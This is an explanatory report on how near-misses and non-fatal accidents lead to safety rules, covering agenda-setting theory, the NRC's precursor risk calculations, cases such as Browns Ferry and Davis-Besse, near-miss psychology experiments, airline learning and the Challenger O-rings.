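# Near-misses and non-fatal accidents that led to safety reform

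## What a near-miss is and how one can lead to a rule

A near-miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly because of luck. Governments and industries write most of their safety rules after people have died, but some rules have resulted from near-misses or from accidents that caused damage but killed nobody. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Many other close calls changed nothing, and some were followed by a fatal accident of the same kind. Tracing how a close call leads to a binding rule requires both safety research on how organisations notice and analyse such events and political science research on how events of any sort reach a government's agenda.

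### Near-misses, accidents and precursors

Safety researchers commonly describe an accident as the end of a sequence in which something departs from normal, further failures follow, and the result is injury, death or destruction. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, define an accident precursor as any such sequence cut short, and a near-miss as one cut short near the end, with only a few elements missing. A dead emergency power supply at a nuclear plant is a precursor even if the main supply never fails, because it is one of the failures needed for a serious accident. Gnoni and Saleh concede that the line between a precursor and a near-miss is partly subjective.

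Aviation defines near-misses unusually explicitly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, uses the term "serious incident" for an event with a high probability of an accident. BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken From ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident bureau, reproduces ICAO's note that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. It is harder to decide what counts as a high probability, and *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2022) explains a two-part test. Investigators first ask whether the event could credibly have grown into an accident, then consider which defences against that accident remained, excluding any that had already failed. If several remained, and all would have had to fail together, the event was an ordinary incident.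 If few or none remained, or only luck prevented the accident, it was a serious one. Two aircraft on a collision course are probably an ordinary incident if both crews obey their automatic collision warnings, but it is a serious incident if two aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other before the controller notices.

A non-fatal accident causes damage, injury or disruption but kills nobody. In aviation, *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2004) defines accidents to include any flight on which someone suffers a serious injury, such as one requiring more than 48 hours in hospital, and any flight that leaves the aircraft in need of major structural repair.

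Five events show how the terms apply.

| Event | Harm it did | Worse outcome it stopped short of | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two airliners pass within 100 feet of each other before the controller notices | None | A mid-air collision | Near-miss |
| Evacuation below Oroville Dam, California, 2017 | A wrecked spillway; more than 180,000 people out of their homes | A collapsing spillway and a flood | Near-miss and non-fatal accident |
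| Three Mile Island reactor accident, Pennsylvania, 1979 | A partly melted reactor core | A large release of radiation | Non-fatal accident; how near a miss is in dispute |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A few deaths, among them an American pilot | Nuclear war | Near-miss |
| Phone calls to New Hampshire voters in a faked voice of President Biden, 2024 | Deception of voters | None in particular | Non-fatal incident |

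The categories overlap, because an event can do harm and still stop well short of what it might have done. A near-miss can even involve deaths. The missile crisis cost lives, but it was a near-miss because it stopped short of nuclear war. The faked phone call was not a near-miss, because nothing interrupted it. Voters heard the calls, and the caller did the harm he or she intended. People may well have taken the ruse as a warning of worse to come, but that does not make it a near-miss.

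Reform means a lasting change in binding rules, equipment, treaties or institutions. A statement, an inquiry or a pause may lead to reform but is not itself reform. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that passing legislation after an event does not prove that a government has learned anything from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

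### The steps from event to rule

Between a close call and a lasting rule lie roughly seven steps:

1. Someone records the event.
2. Someone judges how close it came to disaster.
3. People read it as a weakness in the system, and not as proof that the system works.
4. The finding reaches a person or body with the power to act.
5. A remedy is available.
6. The remedy becomes binding.
7. Somebody keeps it up after attention has moved elsewhere.

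The process that leads from a near-miss to a rule can fail at any step. Recording is an obvious weak point, because the people who know most about a near-miss are often those who nearly caused an accident. Gnoni and Saleh note that named reports give a fuller account and allow follow-up questions, but that fear of liability strongly discourages people from making them. Failures in judging how close an event came to disaster are harder to notice. Gnoni and Saleh recount that, after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, investigators found in both cases that precursors had occurred repeatedly and that NASA's procedures had not revealed how much risk they implied.

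People can agree that an event came close to disaster and still find it reassuring. In *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), a column for the industrial hygiene journal The Synergist, the risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman distinguishes a resilient reading, in which good work prevented the accident, from a vulnerable reading, in which luck did. The nuclear industry took the resilient view of Three Mile Island. Its representatives told the US Congress that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked, according to Birkland's conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019).

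Bodies with authority tend to choose remedies that their authority covers. Birkland's example is American school shootings. Public debate blamed guns, video games, parents and poor funding. Congress, which has little control over schools and cannot easily restrict entertainment, passed harsher penalties and funded school security. Similarly, if a near-miss points to a remedy outside the powers of whoever hears of it, the result may be a rule about something else.

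Some of this has numbers behind it, at least inside companies. Phimister and colleagues (2003), in *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, drew a seven-stage framework for company near-miss programmes from more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. Ten years later Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process into 11 steps in four stages and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their own organisations carried them out. Of the 303 whose answers they analysed, 65% thought that their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned its response well, 51% that it carried the response out well, and 38% that it evaluated the result well. Each stage depends on the one before, so Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the shares:

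0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08

By this estimate, organisations use under a tenth of what they could learn. The figure is rough because it treats the share of people satisfied with a stage as the share of lessons that get through it, and because it rests on the opinions of one profession in one country. The results for the individual stages are more informative. Nearly all respondents (98%) worked in organisations with a formal procedure for reporting incidents, but 19% named reporting as their organisation's main bottleneck, second only to evaluation at 20%, so having a procedure evidently does not make people report. The researchers also studied three companies more closely and found no case in which anyone had checked whether a measure prevented further incidents.

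These studies concern learning within firms. A public rule also has to pass through politics, which adds steps at which the process can fail. If each of the seven steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about one near-miss in five would end in a lasting rule (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). But the steps are probably not independent. A frightening event that the whole country watches gets recorded, reaches powerful people and creates pressure for a remedy all at once, whereas an obscure one has to get through each step separately.

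### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

The standard account of the political steps comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy, describes three streams that develop largely independently. The problem stream consists of the problems that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts and advocates have developed, often long before anyone wanted them. The politics stream consists of who is in office, what interest groups want and what officials take the national mood to be. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready remedy and political willingness coincide. Kingdon called the people who try to join the streams during this period "policy entrepreneurs".

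A near-miss acts mainly on the problem stream. It can make a danger visible, but it does not produce a regulation or change who governs, so it matters whether a remedy already exists. Birkland illustrates this with the USA PATRIOT Act, the law that widened police and intelligence powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years, and Congress passed it long before the official commission on the attacks had reported. The law shows that a prepared remedy can be adopted quickly but may not fit the problem. Opponents of change also understand the timing, and their best course is often to delay until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs.

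Kingdon observed that problems usually need a push before officials take notice, and he called one source of that push a "focusing event". He used the term loosely enough to include a politician's personal experience or a symbol that catches on. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure these events. By his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, a potential focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". Those harms fall, or could fall, on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

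The clause about possible harms expressly allows for events that hurt no one, so it covers near-misses. But the last condition excludes many of them. An error that only a pilot and a controller know about, or that stays in a company's files, cannot draw public attention, however close it came to causing an accident. Birkland first measured the size of events by deaths and the value of damaged property, both of which are zero for a pure near-miss. He also recorded scope, meaning how many people an event might reasonably affect, which can be above zero even for a near-miss. Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez oil spill provide evidence of how much public attention an event without deaths can attract.

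Birkland used the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He judged the effect afterwards, over about two years. DeLeo and colleagues write that most disasters raise media and political attention, but many bring no serious push for change. Single events tend not to open policy windows, and accumulated experience does so more often. Kingdon had similarly noticed that people may dismiss one event as a fluke but suspect a trend when two happen close together. This should help near-misses lead to reform, since they are more common than disasters, provided that someone keeps count of them.

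### The near-misses that left no trace

When a tank explodes, investigators search its history for earlier close calls and almost always find some. Sandman asks whether that tank had more near-misses than tanks that never exploded, and whether tanks in general had more than the rest of the plant. Investigators seldom ask these questions, and the records needed to answer them rarely exist, because near-misses with no accident after them "don't get catalogued". Near-misses that led to reform stay on record because lawmakers and regulators cite them when they explain the new rule. Those that led to neither an accident nor a rule are mostly missing from the record.

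A list of near-misses that changed the law cannot show how often near-misses do so, because it omits those that changed nothing. If a historian finds ten, they could be ten out of twenty comparable events or ten out of two thousand. Even aviation, where a treaty requires states to investigate serious incidents, has gaps. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported a suggestion that states under-investigate them, based on how few reports ICAO holds on serious incidents compared with accidents. Some industries come nearer to a full count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has evaluated precursors across all American reactors since 1979, and European Union law requires member states to report near-misses at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. These programmes count events but do not show which of them led to new rules.

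A list of successes has another weakness. A reform that follows an event may not have been caused by it, and people can give an event all the credit for a change it only hastened. Birkland reports that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the alliance of officials and legislators behind civilian nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

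*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) observed that rare events leave little experience to learn from, and no statistical method will recover close calls that nobody wrote down. A partial remedy is to compare a warning that authorities heeded with a similar one they ignored, and to look for what differed. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and everyone survived. The US aviation regulator issued no binding order, and two years later the same kind of failure killed 346 people near Paris. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, again without deaths, and the same regulator grounded similar aircraft the next day. Both events were vivid, exposed a defect in the aircraft and came close to killing everyone on board, so those features alone cannot explain why only one led to an immediate order. The explanation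 must be something else, such as the regulator's habits, the manufacturer's standing or the number of people watching. One pair is not enough to separate these, because much else also changed in the half-century between the two events. A difference that recurs in pairs from other industries is stronger evidence.

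## Estimating how close an accident came: the nuclear industry's method

It is fair to compare a warning that authorities heeded with one they ignored only if both events came about equally close to disaster. Most industries judge how close an event came by impression, but nuclear regulators calculate it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that an event at an American power reactor would have led to core damage.

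In 1975 the NRC published a study that estimated the risk of hypothetical reactor accidents. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the study advised the agency to analyse real precursors in the same way, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). This advice gained weight after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The programme began that summer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and published its first major report in June 1982, according to a later NRC report.

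### From an event report to a probability

Federal regulations require plant operators to report certain faults and shutdowns. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 of these reports in 2024. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system, and discard about 85% of the reports. NRC analysts examine the rest. They can rule out some events with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. For the others, they use a computer model of the plant.

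The model consists largely of event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its probability, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage gives the total risk. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC conference paper, explains that the programme looks for events that could have led to a loss of core cooling if further failures had occurred.

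To model a real event, the analyst treats the equipment that failed as certain to fail and leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, including equipment that worked on the day, since a pump that started might not have. The analyst also allows for repairs and improvised fixes, but an unusual fix counts only if the plant already had a procedure for it, had trained its operators to carry it out and would have had enough time. The result is the conditional core damage probability.

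An invented example shows the arithmetic. A plant loses its outside power, and three barriers stand between that and core damage:

- a diesel generator, which fails 2 times in 100
- a steam-driven pump, which fails 5 times in 100
- the operators' attempt to restore outside power in time, which fails 10 times in 100

If the core is safe as long as any one barrier holds, and the barriers fail independently, the probability of core damage after a loss of power is

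0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001

Now suppose that the power fails and the diesel generator does not start. Its failure is a fact, so its probability becomes 1:

1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The event had a 1 in 200 chance of damaging the core, even though two barriers remained and one of them worked. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the bad maintenance that disabled the generator had also affected the pump, the pump might have failed half the time, and the estimate would be ten times higher (1 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05).

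Often there is no disturbance at all. Engineers test the generator and find that it has been dead for three months, during which the outside power happened to stay on. In this case the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the risk over those months. If the plant loses outside power once in 25 years, the chance of a loss in any three months is 0.01, so the increase is

0.01 × (0.005 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.00005

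or about 1 in 20,000.

The NRC then compares the result with fixed thresholds. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page, its inspectors use matching colours to rate faults for which they hold the plant's owner responsible.

| Calculated probability of core damage | NRC's term | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | Green |
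| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

In the hypothetical plant, the loss of power with a failed generator counts as a significant precursor, and the three months with an inoperable generator count as an ordinary precursor.

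The threshold can be higher for events that begin with a disturbance, because the NRC does not want to count every routine shutdown. Such an event must be riskier than a shutdown at the same plant in which the reactor loses both its normal supply of cooling water and its main means of removing heat. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and burned for 41 minutes, cutting off normal power to part of the safety equipment. Hunter's report estimates the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, six times the general threshold. But the threshold for such events at Waterford was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

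Analysts calculate the risk whether or not the plant's owner was at fault. In 2023 an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, and the NRC eventually decided that no failing by the owner had caused it. Analysts still calculated the risk, and the failure counted as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors. The NRC also makes an initial estimate within several days of a serious event to decide how large an inspection to carry out. The precursor analysis comes later and covers every fault present at the time, whereas an inspection finding generally covers a single failing.

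### An accident rate without accidents

Because each precursor has a probability attached, analysts can add them up and estimate how often accidents should happen, even over a period in which none did:

accident rate ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation

The NRC's precursor report for 1980–81 used the events of those two years to estimate an industry-wide rate of severe core damage per reactor-year. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

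The NRC's list of significant precursors has 57 entries, dating from 1969 to 2002. The estimated probabilities of core damage for the 41 events before 1980 add up to 1.0, so if the estimates are right, about one of them should have damaged a core. The chance that all 41 would end safely, as they did, was roughly three in ten. The list omits Three Mile Island, where the core did melt. The probabilities for the 16 events since 1980 add up to only 0.06.

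For recent years the total is much smaller. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Each had a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of leading to core damage, which puts the total for all 74 between 0.0003 and 0.003. With about 95 reactors running for ten years, that is between 0.3 and 3 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. Counting accidents alone would give a much less precise estimate, because zero accidents in 950 reactor-years shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1 in 300 per reactor-year.

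The method can overestimate or underestimate risk. Adding up precursors tends to count the same risk more than once. Suppose core damage requires barriers A and B both to fail, and A fails in 10% of disturbances and B in 5%. The expected number of accidents in 1,000 disturbances is five (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). But there would also be about 95 disturbances in which only A failed, each scoring 0.05, and about 45 in which only B failed, each scoring 0.10. These scores add up to 9.25, nearly twice the expected number of accidents. With three barriers that rarely fail, the sum approaches six times the expected number.

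Maintenance causes a smaller version of the same problem. The NRC's models already assume that a typical emergency generator is out of service for about 32 hours in any three months. An analyst who added an actual outage of 15 hours would count it twice, so the NRC tells its analysts to model only outages that exceed the normal allowance.

Other features make the estimate too low, because the calculation can include only failures that someone has reported and modelled. Most plant models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. Analysts began including earthquakes in the analysis of all equipment faults only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. Operators usually do not have to report the failure of one of several duplicate parts, and analysts look back no more than a year for other faults that overlapped with the one they are studying.

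The counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because the screening rules for those years generally discarded failures that left a backup in place. On the other hand, the simpler calculations in use until 1992 may have made individual events look too dangerous. The total of 1.0 for the years before 1980 is therefore rough, but the fall since then is too large for changes in method alone to explain. The NRC treats precursor data as only one input when it judges safety.

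### The Browns Ferry fire

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975, has the highest probability on the NRC's list, 0.4. An engineer started it while using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. Nobody died, but the fire spread along the cable trays and damaged the control cables of two reactors. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They shut the reactor down by hand, opened relief valves to lower the pressure, and kept the core cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

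The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains why the rescue could easily have failed. Workers relied on spare parts that no rule required the warehouse to stock, and on pumps that received less testing than safety equipment. They had so little time that one mistake or misunderstanding could have used it up. In 1982 the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

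The plant had plenty of backup systems, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to disable them all. In November 1980 the NRC adopted fire protection rules, known as Appendix R, for plants licensed before 1979. The rules required that one set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown survive any single fire. Owners could separate duplicate sets of cables with a barrier that could resist fire for three hours. Or they could install detectors and automatic sprinklers and either leave 20 feet of clear space between the cables or enclose one set in a one-hour barrier.

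Compliance took decades. Owners applied for hundreds of exemptions, and in the early 1990s the NRC found that a widely used barrier material did not resist fire for as long as its maker had claimed. In 2004 the agency let plants follow a standard based on calculations of fire risk instead of the fixed distances and times. Browns Ferry received approval to switch to it in 2015, 40 years after the fire.

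The rules came out almost two years before the 39% figure, so the figure cannot have prompted them. The fire had left burned cables that anybody could inspect, and its cause made the remedy clear. A high probability evidently does not by itself make an event famous or its remedy obvious. An event at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978 scores nearly as high, at 0.3, but never became as well known. A power supply to the instruments failed, the reactor shut down, and the instruments wrongly showed enough water in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Operators were slow to send in more water, so the steam generators boiled dry.

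### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors, including a stuck valve in 1977 that foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. The most recent of the seven is also the last significant precursor at any American reactor. In that case, unlike Browns Ferry, the NRC estimated the risk before anyone knew what was wrong.

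In 2001 engineers at other plants found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it. They settled instead on a shutdown in mid-February, partly because they calculated that a few more weeks would add little risk.

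The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff's risk estimate dealt with cracked nozzles, but the damage had gone further. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the staff's estimate had been flawed and too low. Even that estimate exceeded the risk that the NRC generally accepted.

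The later precursor analysis estimated the probability at 6 in 1,000. It combined the cracks and the corroded lid with two other faults: debris could have clogged the emergency cooling system's sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down during a long emergency.

The plant stayed shut for two years. In February 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of the lids of all reactors of the same general type, and in 2008 it added the requirement to its permanent regulations. It published the combined risk figure in 2004, so here too the order came first. Only the earlier estimate affected a decision at the time, by helping to justify the delay.

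In both cases the regulator acted because of physical damage, and the precursor analysis came afterwards. The analysis seems more useful for keeping attention on events that cause no visible damage. In the late 1990s the NRC's goals allowed no more than one significant precursor a year, and by the 2000s they allowed none. The agency includes any significant precursor in its annual reports to Congress, so Congress learns of any event that scores high enough, even if no journalist has heard of it.

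### Whether minor events share causes with major ones

All counting of near-misses rests on the assumption that small events are related to large ones. The best-known form of this assumption is a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published in 1931. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a pyramid and infer that reducing the events at the base will also reduce those at the top.

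Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check how he arrived at his numbers. They add that minor injuries have fallen faster than serious ones in recent decades, which could not happen if the ratio were fixed. Even if the ratio were exact, reducing near-misses would not necessarily reduce serious accidents. A factory might have 300 near-misses a year, of which 290 are slips on wet floors and 10 are pressure alarms on a chemical tank. Better flooring could remove 97% of the near-misses without reducing the risk of an explosion.

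A weaker claim is that near-misses and accidents often have the same causes, whatever the ratio between them. Gnoni and Saleh rely on it when they argue that removing the causes of near-misses helps to prevent accidents. Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, looked for evidence by reviewing 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other hazardous industries. He also interviewed 17 people who worked on patient safety in England and 35 in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. Writers regularly cited the assumption that near-misses and accidents share causes, but he found that nobody had validated it for the different types of patient-safety event. He found no evidence that learning from near-misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence that it had improved safety in the other industries.

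This does not show that the causes differ, because serious accidents in aviation or nuclear power are so rare that a real benefit would be hard to detect. Woodier still judged near-miss reports useful as part of a wider safety system, but his findings count against the common practice of assuming from theory alone that a near-miss programme works.

The precursor programme counts an event only if a path in the event tree leads from it to core damage, so a slip on a wet floor does not count. This makes a precursor more informative than an ordinary near-miss report, but only to the extent that the model contains the right paths. The NRC staff's 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse did not include them.

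Even among precursors, the number of events is a poor guide to the risk. Of the 165 reports in 2024, 24 needed further analysis and nine turned out to be precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor, which the operator had not reported. Most of the ten involved emergency diesel generators, and one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted twice because it served two reactors. Over three years, generator failures produced 16 precursors, matching the record set in 1990–92. Yet most of the decade's total risk came from two events, so the annual count can vary widely while the risk barely changes.

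U.S. reactors showed little sign of serious trouble in 2025. No event at a power plant met the criteria for the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* in that fiscal year. Five reactors needed an additional inspection and none needed anything stricter, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

Future counts may be harder to compare with these. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, and in February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed changing both routine inspections and how inspectors screen their findings. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, presented the changes as a gain in efficiency. The commissioners have since approved revisions in both areas, which the law firm Morgan Lewis calls the most substantial since the inspection system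 began in 2000. If inspectors look at less equipment or rate fewer faults above green, the number of precursors could fall even if reactors are no safer.

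## How people and organisations read a lucky escape

People can draw opposite conclusions from a lucky escape. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely may resolve never to do it again, or may decide that a few drinks make no difference. An estimate like the NRC's can show how close an event came to disaster, but people still have to decide whether to treat the event as a warning. In experiments, they mostly did not do so unless something drew their attention to the harm they had escaped.

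### Experiments with managers, storms and oil rigs

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have run many of these experiments with colleagues. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. Participants gave the lucky and successful managers about the same marks, but gave different marks to the manager whose mission failed. They judged the outcome more than the decisions that led to it. An organisation that judges its managers this way has little reason to ask what nearly went wrong.

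Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs for the students among them. Everyone saw data on how often the rover's wheels failed, but one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. That group made riskier choices and felt safer, though its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance that a wheel would fail.

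In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked members of the public, and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, how much flood insurance they would buy. In both groups, people told about an earlier near-miss chose less insurance, and Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* adds that some chose none. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage and asked participants whether they would evacuate before a hurricane. The near-miss still made people less willing to leave. It should have made no difference, because escaping one storm by luck does not make a house better able to withstand the next.

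Peter Sandman writes in AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near-misses as warnings before an accident. The result for specialists is some evidence against this, since expertise in risk evidently does not guarantee that habit.

The opposite can also happen. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared near-misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur (the resilient reading) with those they saw as disasters that almost happened (the vulnerable reading). Their scenarios were a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and an oil rig drilling in deep water. In all three, the resilient reading led to riskier choices and the vulnerable reading to more precautions. The pattern held for people with different amounts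 of real experience of the hazard.

A visible sign of harm often makes a near-miss alarming. A homeowner can easily picture a tree on the roof after a hurricane drops one on the car next door, but has nothing in particular to remember if the hurricane turns back to sea. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested this by telling some participants about a past near-miss that did no harm, others about one with conspicuous bad news attached, and others nothing. Those who heard about the harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups.

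The researchers also measured two things that might explain the result. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same whatever they had heard, but their optimism varied with the kind of near-miss, and a statistical analysis suggested that the near-miss affected precautions through optimism. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers controlled what people heard about the storm but only measured their optimism, so something else could have changed both the optimism and the precautions.

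If people act on how dangerous something feels, correcting their calculations may not help. In *Close encounters*, an article for people who work on disaster preparedness, Dillon says that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act. She suggests that people who escaped unharmed may also need to hear about the harm a similar event could do.

Real storms give less consistent results. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2023), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 Florida residents by telephone in 2019 while the hurricane was heading for them. It never made landfall in the state, and several months later the researchers questioned 255 of the same households again. Average worry about flooding had fallen slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4, but concern about the consequences and estimates of flood probability and damage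 had not changed significantly. This fits the idea that near-misses affect feelings more than calculations. But the first interviews took place during an emergency, so the lower worry may just be relief. Dillon also describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for the first storm, which struck North Carolina instead, and this false alarm had only a minor influence on their decisions when the second one came.

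The experiments show even less about governments. Participants mostly made hypothetical choices, alone and in one sitting, about a house or a simulated project. A government decides through committees over months or years, under pressure from industries and voters, and it employs people whose job is to look for danger. Dillon says researchers have yet to study groups in which some members have had reassuring near-misses and others alarming ones. Even officials who are alarmed may lack a remedy or the power to impose it. The experiments are therefore more useful for explaining why people don't become alarmed than for predicting how a legislature responds when they do.

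### What airlines learned from near-misses

Airlines have recorded both accidents and near-misses for decades, which allows a test outside the laboratory. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between airlines. Safety improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

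Peter Madsen explains in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from a near-miss if it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. A new kind of failure meets neither condition. Staff may file the first few cases under another category or as minor faults, and it may take an accident to show that the failure needs its own category. A single accident at any airline may be enough, since airlines learn from each other's crashes.

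Part of this pattern could be sensible. If some kinds of near-miss hardly ever lead to accidents, an airline can ignore them with little effect on its safety record. It is hard to tell from the data which kinds are harmless and which are dangerous but have not yet produced a crash. Engineers can sometimes identify the dangerous ones before a crash by using event trees, as nuclear analysts do.

Even a familiar kind of near-miss can be hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues cite one month of surveillance data from four American airports, during which no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 of these events, New York's Kennedy airport 8, Minneapolis 6 and Memphis 5. Memphis had the fewest events but the highest rate, at about 30 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with 9 at Minneapolis, 8 at Atlanta and 5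 at Kennedy. A high rate could mean that controllers are taking more risk or that they are better at handling aircraft close together.

Managers can help their staff notice near-misses. A NASA study that Madsen co-wrote, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognised more of them when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. NASA had a strong reason to look into this because it had lost two space shuttles after repeated warnings.

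### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her work on the Challenger disaster of 1986. It means gradually accepting a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. In Challenger's case the sign was damage to the O-rings, the rubber rings that kept burning gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had a primary and a secondary ring, and the design did not allow for any erosion of either.

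The limit of what NASA accepted moved in stages:

1. Early tests pointed to a serious flaw in the joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what the tests implied, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable.
2. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring. The joint still held. Engineers began to treat some erosion as tolerable, provided that it was shallower than the damage a ring had survived in tests.
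3. In December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the shuttle. Flights continued.
4. Erosion became more common in 1984 and 1985. Because engineers now expected it, each damaged ring that held seemed to confirm that they understood the problem.
5. On a flight in the spring of 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. In July NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Presidential Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, had both imposed such constraints and regularly waived them.

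Any erosion of the shuttle's O-rings was a departure from the design. NASA still used each safe return to justify the next flight, and eventually it kept flying even after the loss of a primary O-ring.

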